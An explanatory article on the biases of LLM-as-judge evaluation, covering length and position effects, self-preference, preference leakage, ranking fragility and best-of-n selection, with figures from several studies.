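The paper gives no uncertainty interval for the family effect. The effect is also hard to separate from ability. If GPT-4 judges every comparison, its verdicts would look the same whether it favors GPT models or those models are better. The paper attributes the pairwise verdicts to GPT-4 but also reports how much position bias varies between judges, so it isn't clear what evidence separates the two explanations.

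The direction of the corrections is also in doubt. According to the caption of the paper's chart of corrected scores, models affiliated with the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections, but removing an unfair bonus should lower a model's score. The caption may have the direction backwards, or other corrections may have outweighed this one, but the text doesn't explain it. The τ of 0.80 is therefore reasonable evidence that allowing for bias can reorder a leaderboard, but poor evidence for which models should move up or down.

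In the data, Claude v1 appeared second far more often than first, while the reverse was true for Llama 13B. If the judge does favour the second answer, that schedule helps Claude v1 and hurts Llama 13B. Random assignment would have put each model in both positions about equally often.

Katoch and colleagues also simulated tournaments among 30 models whose true order they knew, using six ways of scheduling comparisons. When the schedule gave models unequal exposure, rankings based on plain win rates stopped improving well short of the true order, even with the largest samples. This matches the arithmetic above, though the simulated judges had only the kinds of bias the researchers gave them.

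### AlpacaEval and the length correction

AlpacaEval was an early leaderboard on which answer length visibly affected the rankings. It gave each model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score was its average chance of winning. The designers randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers but did not correct for length, because the human readers in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once developers began to compete on the leaderboard, they could raise their scores by making answers much longer than human readers would have rewarded.

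*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's win rate changes when the same model is asked for shorter or longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, which would have put it ahead of Mixtral 8x7B's standard answers at 18.3%.

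Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ(θm − θb + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb) γx).

The first part, θm − θb, is the difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second part, ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh flattens out, lengthening an already very long answer adds little. In the third part, γx is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

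The length-controlled win rate leaves out the second part and averages the rest over all instructions:

win rate = 100 × average of σ(θm − θb + (ψm − ψb) γx).

In an invented example, a model is weaker than the baseline by 0.4, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the difficulty term is zero. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The judge then prefers the model with probability σ(0.61 − 0.4), or 55%. Without the length term, the probability would be σ(−0.4), or 40%.

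After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. In March 2024, a Mistral-based model from Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%, above Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, and its answers were almost twice as long as Claude's. With length control, its win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places.

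The corrected order was also closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, so the improvement is suggestive but not firmly established.

Even with length control, Claude 2.1's score ranged from 18.2% to 30.3% depending on the prompt. Some of that spread may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. A formula that treats the effect of length as error also removes credit for the useful part of a longer answer. Length control also didn't correct for headings, lists or tone. Dubois and colleagues noted that similar terms could handle other biases, but an analyst has to suspect a bias before adding a term for it.

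The correction could itself be manipulated. In one test, manipulated answers gained 22 points from it, and a safeguard reduced the gain to 8.5. Researchers later showed that giving the same contentless output to every prompt could score highly on benchmarks of this kind.

### How much the stated criteria explain

AlpacaEval's length effect was easy to study because length can be counted, but other influences on a verdict have no obvious measure. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for these influences indirectly, by checking how well a judge's verdicts on the stated criteria explain its overall verdict.

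The researchers used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions taken from Chatbot Arena. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted the overall verdict from the five criterion ratings, and a more flexible version that allowed the criteria to interact. If a judge applied any fixed weighting of the criteria, the formula would explain nearly all the variation in its verdicts.

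The unexplained share was

- 26% for GPT-4o-mini,
- 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo,
- 52% for QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched on and about 60% with it off,
- 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning and 87% to 91% without.

These shares don't measure bias directly. An unexplained verdict may come from a bias toward bold headings, but it may also be random or reflect something sensible that the five criteria leave out, such as whether the answer addressed the user's real problem. Unreadable verdicts can also raise the shares, because the software recorded them as "no preference". Still, the result shows that a published list of criteria gives readers little information about what decided the ranking, at least with the weaker judges.

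The models also ranked similarly on different criteria, with most correlations between the rankings above 0.93. One explanation is a halo effect, in which a judge that likes an answer scores it higher on every criterion. But better models may also be better in most respects, which would produce high correlations without any fault in the judge. Feuer and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their data can't rule out the second.

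They also criticise the last step, which converts the verdicts into Elo-style scores. After the conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation between models, and the ranking looked very stable. They argue that the conversion hides how uncertain the individual verdicts were. Averaging over 500 questions always smooths out random variation, which is harmless in itself. But if the judge consistently rewards some feature outside the criteria, averaging also removes the visible noise that might have made a reader suspicious.

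The study covers one benchmark, one rubric and four judges that were not the most capable models even in 2025. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest unexplained share, so stronger judges may follow their criteria more closely, but the study didn't test stronger ones.

### A contest with automatic and human rankings

The WMT 2025 translation contest offers a rare comparison between automatic rankings and human evaluation. Its organisers first ranked the systems automatically, then paid people, many of them professional translators, to evaluate the leading ones in 16 language pairs. For most of these pairs, the annotators marked errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100.

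For most languages, the automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) averaged five measures with equal weight. Two were LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which scored each passage without seeing a human translation. The other three were smaller models trained to imitate human ratings of translations. The organisers warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these measures.

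Automatic scoring ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, first in all but one language pair, but human evaluators disagreed, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). They placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, while Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically tied with the best in only two, Italian and Korean. Its developers had trained it using a larger version of one of the metrics and an LLM judge with the same prompt as in the automatic ranking, which may explain its lead there.

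The separate scores for Egyptian Arabic suggest a cause other than the LLM judges. The table combines the automatic results from the preliminary report with the human scores published later.

| System | Automatic place | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10th | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15th | 80.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th | 84.5 | 79.5 | 60.6 |
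| DeepSeek-V3 | 11th | 75.7 | 74.2 | 56.8 |
| Claude 4 | 13th | 80.0 | 76.5 | 55.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 3rd | 73.9 | 80.0 | 3.2 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the combined table because it came first, or tied for first, on all three trained metrics, although neither judge put it higher than seventh. GPT-4.1, as judge, gave its five highest scores to the same five systems that people scored highest, so it ranked the leaders much better than the combined table did. The pattern was similar for Czech, where GPT-4.1 as judge and people both put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while all three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT.

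The judges still made a serious mistake in Arabic. People gave Shy-hunyuan-MT and Algharb 3.2 out of 100, but both judges gave them more than 73, and Command A put Algharb first. Dialect is the likely reason. Kocmi and colleagues note that many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian Arabic that the task required. The judges' prompt named the target language, but they seem to have hardly penalised fluent text in the wrong variety. Either judge's scores for these two systems would have misled a user in Cairo who wanted natural local speech.

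The human scores also have problems. Agreement between annotators, measured as a correlation where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was 0.23 for Chinese. In Serbian, some annotators apparently marked down whole passages for using the Latin alphabet. But annotator error is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 70 points for Egyptian Arabic, because agreement there was high.

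The automatic ranking also influenced which systems people evaluated. The organisers could evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair, so they took the eight highest-ranked systems that met limits on size and training data, then filled the remaining places from the top of the automatic table. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system that the automatic measures undervalued could therefore miss the human evaluation that might have corrected the error. In Arabic, IRB-MT ranked 22nd automatically but received one of the eight places reserved for smaller systems, and people ranked it sixth among the machines.

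### What high agreement with human rankings means

Some evidence supports judge-based leaderboards. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, and Arena-Hard Auto reports a strong correlation with human rankings. Dubois and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, when used as judges, ranked five models in the same order, although Claude 3 Opus's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo varied from 40.4% to 47.5% depending on the judge.

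This is good evidence that a judge can separate strong models from weak ones. It is much weaker evidence about neighbours in the table. Spearman's correlation, ρ (rho), for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. For 38 models, a correlation of 0.98 leaves room for a typical difference of about two places per model, and 0.94 for almost four. Suppose a judge got 33 of the 38 places exactly right but put the top five in reverse order. The sum Σd² would be 40, and the correlation would still be 0.996.

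A buyer can therefore rely on such a correlation to avoid the bottom half of a table, but learns little from it when choosing between the first and third models. The five models that kept their order under three judges were a fairly easy test because they ranged widely in ability, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo.

The human ranking is also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its visitors may respond more to surface features than to accuracy, which is harder to check. If visitors and the judge both prefer long answers, this raises the correlation between their rankings.

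### Whether human votes give a sturdier ranking

Replacing the judge with human voters doesn't make a leaderboard robust. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few verdicts they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each verdict contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential verdicts, and recalculated the scores to confirm that the ranking changed.

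| Leaderboard | Source of verdicts | Verdicts removed | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The human ranking was more fragile than the LLM judge's on Chatbot Arena but less fragile on MT-Bench, and Huang and colleagues concluded that neither source was systematically worse. They attribute MT-Bench's robustness to its carefully designed questions and expert graders. MT-Bench also had only six models, and wide gaps between models make any ranking harder to overturn.

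Two human votes decided which of two nearly tied preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first on Chatbot Arena. The second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those two losses moved it to first. A strong judge model later described both votes as unlike what a typical user would prefer. Nobody removes votes this selectively in practice, so the test is a worst case. Still, if two odd votes can decide first place, the ranking doesn't show which of the two models is better.

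A ranking can be robust, however, and still be wrong because the judge is biased. In the example of models A and B, the worse model has about 25,790 wins to 24,210 after 50,000 comparisons with the biased judge. Putting the better model first would require removing about 1,575 of the worse model's wins, or 3.2% of all verdicts. By this test, the wrong ranking is more robust than any of the four in the table. A robustness check can reveal that a lead is too thin to trust, but passing it doesn't show that the judge is fair.

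### Luck and bias at the top of the table

The leading model's score tends to be too high even when every verdict is fair. If several models are about equally good, the one that the questions happen to favour finishes first, and its score includes that luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of questions, ranked the models again on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set.

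The top scores were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The largest overstatement was on a LiveBench instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models were statistically hard to separate from the leader. The two benchmarks of judged response quality had much less of this problem:

- On AlpacaEval 2, with 805 tasks, the top score fell from 77.83% to 77.29%, and three models shared the leading group.
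- On WildBench v2, with 988 tasks, the overstatement was 0.09 points, and two models shared the leading group.

These corrections take the judge's verdicts as given, so they account only for luck in the choice of questions. On the original AlpacaEval scoring, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its score by 14 points, far more than the half point from luck. Using four times as many tasks would roughly halve the effect of luck on the winning score but would not change a judge's preference for detail.

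Picking the top-ranked model also selects for bias in its favour. If the judge gives 20 equally good models different bonuses for their styles, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the model with the largest bonus will lead the table. Its bonus will average about 0.37, enough to win 59% of comparisons with a model that gets no bonus. The winner's expected bonus grows as more models enter.

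Developers can add to this effect by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the one with the best score. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a 2025 dispute in which researchers accused Chatbot Arena of letting large companies do this through private testing. The site's operators rejected the accusations. On a leaderboard scored by an LLM judge, the same practice would favour the version whose style best suits the judge.

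### Which leaderboards rely on judges

How much of this applies to a given table depends on who or what decides each comparison. Well-known leaderboards differ in this respect:

| Leaderboard | What decides the score |
|---|---|
| Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena | votes by visitors to the site |
| GDPval-AA | a panel of LLM judges |
| AlpacaEval 2, WildBench v2, Arena-Hard Auto | an LLM judge |
| SWE-bench Verified | success or failure on 500 programming tasks |
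| WMT 2025 | human annotators for leading systems, automatic measures for the rest |

Arena is the most prominent of these for open-ended conversation. An LLM judge's bias does not directly affect its votes, but its visitors' tastes do, and Huang and colleagues found that its margins are thin. SWE-bench Verified avoids questions of taste by scoring success or failure, but it covers only tasks with a checkable result.

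A leaderboard's name may not show whether people or a model judged the answers. Arena-Hard Auto takes its questions from Chatbot Arena, but a model grades the answers, and Huang and colleagues analysed a version of the Chatbot Arena data with verdicts from an LLM. Anyone comparing two published ranks needs to check who or what gave the verdicts and, if it was a model, which model, what prompt it used and whether the scores were corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues report AlpacaEval results with and without a length correction, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranks 20 places apart in the two columns, although the answers and the judge are the same.

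## Judges that grade their own model family

Some leaderboards use a judge that is itself being ranked, or that comes from the same developer as a ranked model. The refit of MT-Bench in the previous section found that judges gave higher scores to models from their own family, but it could not separate favouritism from differences in ability. Studies designed to separate the two find that many judges rate their own answers higher than outside judges do, while some rate them lower.

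### Why a judge's score for itself proves little

A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers to 500 AlpacaEval prompts with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, but three outside judges gave it 54.5%, so by their standard it underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so the two models' ratings alone would have suggested that Qwen mildly favored its own answers.

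Chen and colleagues describe the problem with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the judge's own answer is better than its rival's by δ, and the judge adds a bonus b to its own. It then chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would choose it with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference:

DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

Nobody can observe δ directly, so the paper estimates the second term from the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It calls these verdicts "gold", which overstates their reliability, because on 100 pairs the three judges together agreed with human annotators 74% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43).

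The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. A bonus of 0.5 produces a DBG score of 8.7 points if the judge's own answers are better by 1, but only 1.8 points if they are better by 3. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad will also seem to prefer itself whenever its own answers are poor. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version, and Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time. If the outside judges picked the 0.5B model's answers 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without any preference for itself.

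### Comparing ranks for the same answer

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hold the answer fixed and change only the judge. Every model answers a question, and every model then ranks all the answers, with 1 as the best. For each answer,

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from its own model.

A positive value means that the model places its own answer nearer the top than the others do. Here is an example with four models and made-up ranks:

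| | Answer by A | Answer by B | Answer by C | Answer by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average from outside judges | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Answer Rank Bias | +2.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1.00 |

Judge B ranks its own answer first, but its bias is small because the other judges rank that answer almost as high. Judge D ranks its own answer third, one place higher than the other judges do. Counting only how often each judge ranks its own answer first would miss D's bias.

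The +0.33 for B and C comes entirely from judge A, which moved both answers down one place by promoting its own. One judge's self-preference therefore slightly raises the measured bias of the others. If eight judges otherwise agree but promote their own answers by an average of one place, the measured bias is about 1.14.

### The medical study

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' identities hidden and the order shuffled. Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average places below are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

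| Model | Average place from outside judges | Average place from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

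If GPT-5.6 Sol were a benchmark's only judge, it would place itself near the top, although the other seven judges put it in the middle. Claude Opus 5 looks only moderately biased, but its bias could hardly have been larger than 1.0 because outside judges already ranked its answers second on average. The small biases measured for the two Qwen models may partly reflect ranking errors, because a careless judge tends to place its own weak answers nearer the middle.

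GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It probably gives low scores in general, which is why Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on ranks.

Without the five grading criteria, the average bias on a sample of 100 questions was 1.26 places, so the criteria were not causing it. Showing the judges who had written each answer, in a test on 200 questions, reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names is a weak safeguard.

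In a second test, each model played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places, and these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Longer answers to single questions did rank higher, by an average of 1.31 places for each doubling in length. But self-preference was weaker for longer answers and stronger in longer conversations, so length does not explain it.

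Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may still be right about its own answers and the outside judges wrong.

### Stronger judges are not reliably fairer

Yang and colleagues tested 20 models in April 2026 using pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored within a quarter point of each other. Each model judged its own answer against an equally good one, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted, as a baseline, how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

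LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Seventeen of the 20 models had a statistically significant bias for or against their own answers.

Bias had no clear relationship with ability. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were in between. This is better evidence about ability than the comparison of Qwen sizes, because a judge that guesses between equally good answers gets a bias of about zero.

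Yang and colleagues say the baseline also removes a judge's general style preferences, but it cannot do so as defined. It counts each pair of answers from other models twice, once with each answer as the chosen one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the answers swap positions. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will still appear to favour itself. This does the same damage to a leaderboard as real self-preference, although the cause is a preference for length.

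The direction of the bias varied just as much in an earlier study. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, computed separate Elo ratings from each judge's verdicts on Arena-Hard answers, then compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average it received from the others. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower and GLM-4-Flash 90% higher. On the researchers' own dataset, the range was narrower, from −21% to +56%.

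These percentages are hard to interpret because an Elo scale has no natural zero, so the same 100-point gap is 10% of a rating of 1,000 but less than 7% of a rating of 1,500. The direction of the bias is more informative. GPT-4o underrated itself here, while both GPT-5.6 models strongly favoured themselves in the medical study, so a developer cannot assume that a newer judge will behave like its predecessor.

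### What a judge responds to in its own answers

Judges favour their own answers even when the names are hidden, so something in the text must cause the preference, and style is part of it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one shared style and repeated the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 after a different rewrite. The remaining preference may come from the content or from traces of style that the rewriting missed.

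*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool, so no set contained a model's own wording. Self-preference disappeared, and after controlling for quality and severity, judges scored their own sets slightly lower than other models' sets. When the sets were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them. Model names had no such effect in the medical study, perhaps because a judge does not always connect a product name with itself.

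Clear criteria reduce self-preference in some cases. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a health benchmark graded by rubric, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias.

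### Preference leakage

If judges respond to style, a judge can favour a model that was trained on text the judge wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem, which arises when the judge is the same as, or related to, the model that produced the training data. The judge and the model it grades may come from different developers, in which case their names don't reveal the connection.

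Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used base versions of both, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that the trained "student" models would not carry over habits from other chatbots. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

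On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student. Gemini, judging the same contest, gave GPT-4o's student 36.8% and its own 63.2%. Each judge therefore put its own student ahead. The preference leakage score measures how far each student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges:

- GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% above that.
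- Gemini's student averaged 54.05%, and 63.2% is 16.9% above that.
- The mean of the two, 18.4%, is the score.

Averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pairing scored 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen, and the GPT-4o and Llama pairing scored close to zero with both. A score near zero doesn't prove that either judge is fair, because the score only detects disagreement between the two judges and would also be zero if both preferred the same student for the same bad reason.

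The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. These results all come from the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini or from variations on them:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
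| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student was trained. It was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers that the student then trained on. Mixing in human-written text or answers from other models reduced the score in proportion to the amount added, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

The judges did little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell, with 82% accuracy, which of the three students had written an answer. The answers evidently carried a recognisable style from the teachers, and rewriting them to remove it cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

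The evidence from real leaderboards is weaker. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with those on Chatbot Arena. Three Vicuna models, which they class as students of the GPT series, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The gap is too small, and three models are too few, to establish that leakage was the cause.

### When a search system uses its own grader

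A document search system can run the judge as one of its parts, which goes further than learning from it. Researchers test search systems by grading how relevant each retrieved passage is to a query. People traditionally do the grading at TREC, a long-running series of such tests organised by the US standards institute NIST.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human grades with those of UMBRELA, a tool that prompts an LLM to grade passages for relevance. The two sets of grades ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams similarly, and the researchers suggested that UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading.

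*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) argues against substituting LLM grades for human ones. The system rankings produced by UMBRELA and by human graders had an overall Kendall's tau of 0.89, but among the 20 best systems it was 0.51, so about one pair in four was ordered differently. One entry had been built to exploit LLM grading. Its makers collected documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ordered the results mainly by those grades. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human graders.

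Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated them again:

| | Before reordering | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Tau between UMBRELA and people, top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Tau, top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40 after reordering, so UMBRELA and people ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA judged them, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

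People consistently graded the reordered results higher, so the reordering did improve the systems, but it also made it harder to tell which system was best. Part of the fall in tau may have a simpler explanation, because reordering everything by the same grades makes systems more alike, and people had graded only 27 queries. These factors can't explain the inflated scores, though.

Dietz's essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how a judge's scores could become misleading without anyone cheating. Researchers first find that a judge agrees with people. Developers then build the same kind of judge into their systems because it improves results. The judge now grades systems that already follow its preferences, so the earlier check no longer applies. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-search method.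 BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of its quality.

The essay argues that changing the judge, hiding its prompt or using several judges offers only temporary protection, because developers can build the same measures into their systems. It proposes collecting fresh human grades for the current systems in every round, since developers can also train on old human grades.

### What to ask of a published comparison

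Once a reader knows which model judged, the next thing to check is whether that model or a close relative was also being judged. This matters especially in medicine, where a review cited by Ansari and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges. A good report gives each judge's results separately. For example, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the win rate each judge gave its own family with the average from the other judges. The Gemma judge's rate was 3.80 points higher than that average, and the Llama judge's was 2.63 points higher. A correction of that size could erase a two-point lead but not a ten-point one.

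A small model trained on GPT-4o's answers can benefit from a GPT judge just as an OpenAI model can, so it also matters where the training data of the models being compared came from. Readers may be unable to find out, because developers often do not disclose it.

That makes it more important to check whether an outside judge ranks the models in the same order. This judge should grade the same answers and, as far as anyone can tell, be unrelated to both the models being ranked and the models that wrote their training data. If the leader changes with the judge, the comparison has not established a winner, and the best way to settle it is to have people judge a sample of the answers. If the order holds, self-preference is unlikely to explain it, though two unrelated judges can still share a bias toward length or formatting.

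## Choosing the best answer from several

A judge can rank models well and still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one prompt. A leaderboard averages the judge's verdicts over hundreds of prompts, so random mistakes on single prompts largely cancel out. But when the judge chooses an answer for a user, the user sees only the answer the judge picked, so a mistake on that prompt isn't averaged out.

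Best-of-n selection keeps the top-scoring of n answers, so only the order of the scores matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the gaps between its scores. Recalibrating a judge's scores doesn't improve its choice either, if the recalibration preserves their order. If the judge gives the worse answer 80 and the better one 75, the worse answer will still rank first after the scores are converted.

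Two other uses of judges involve the same task. A developer who filters training data can generate several answers to each prompt, keep the ones a judge prefers, and train a model on those. In automatic prompt improvement, a program rewrites a system's instructions, tries each version on a set of test cases and, as *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) describes, keeps a single version for all later inputs. If a judge grades the results, it has to tell which version gave the better answer to the same case.

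The three uses differ in how far a mistake spreads. A wrong pick in best-of-n affects only one answer. A filter's mistakes affect every model trained on the data it selects, and a bad instruction affects every later answer until someone removes it.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four reasonable answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random. Landesberg measured quality with a reference score between 0 and 1, taken from an earlier project and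 used as given.

The main measure is recovery:

recovery = (J − R) / (B − R).

J is the average reference score of the judge's picks, R is the average for random picks, and B is the average for a selector that always finds the best answer. Random choice gives 0% and perfect choice gives 100%.

In Landesberg's example, four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector gets 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and averages (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4, or about 0.74. J then equals R, so recovery is zero. If the judge tied only the top two, J would be 0.80 and recovery about 37%. Recovery is negative when the judge does worse than random selection. A judge that always chose the 0.70 answer, perhaps because of its formatting, would have a recovery of −27%.

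GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, which many teams would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

### Prompt-level and candidate-level agreement

The overall correlation was much higher than the recovery because it mixes two kinds of agreement. Any score can be split into two parts:

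score = average for the prompt + the answer's difference from that average.

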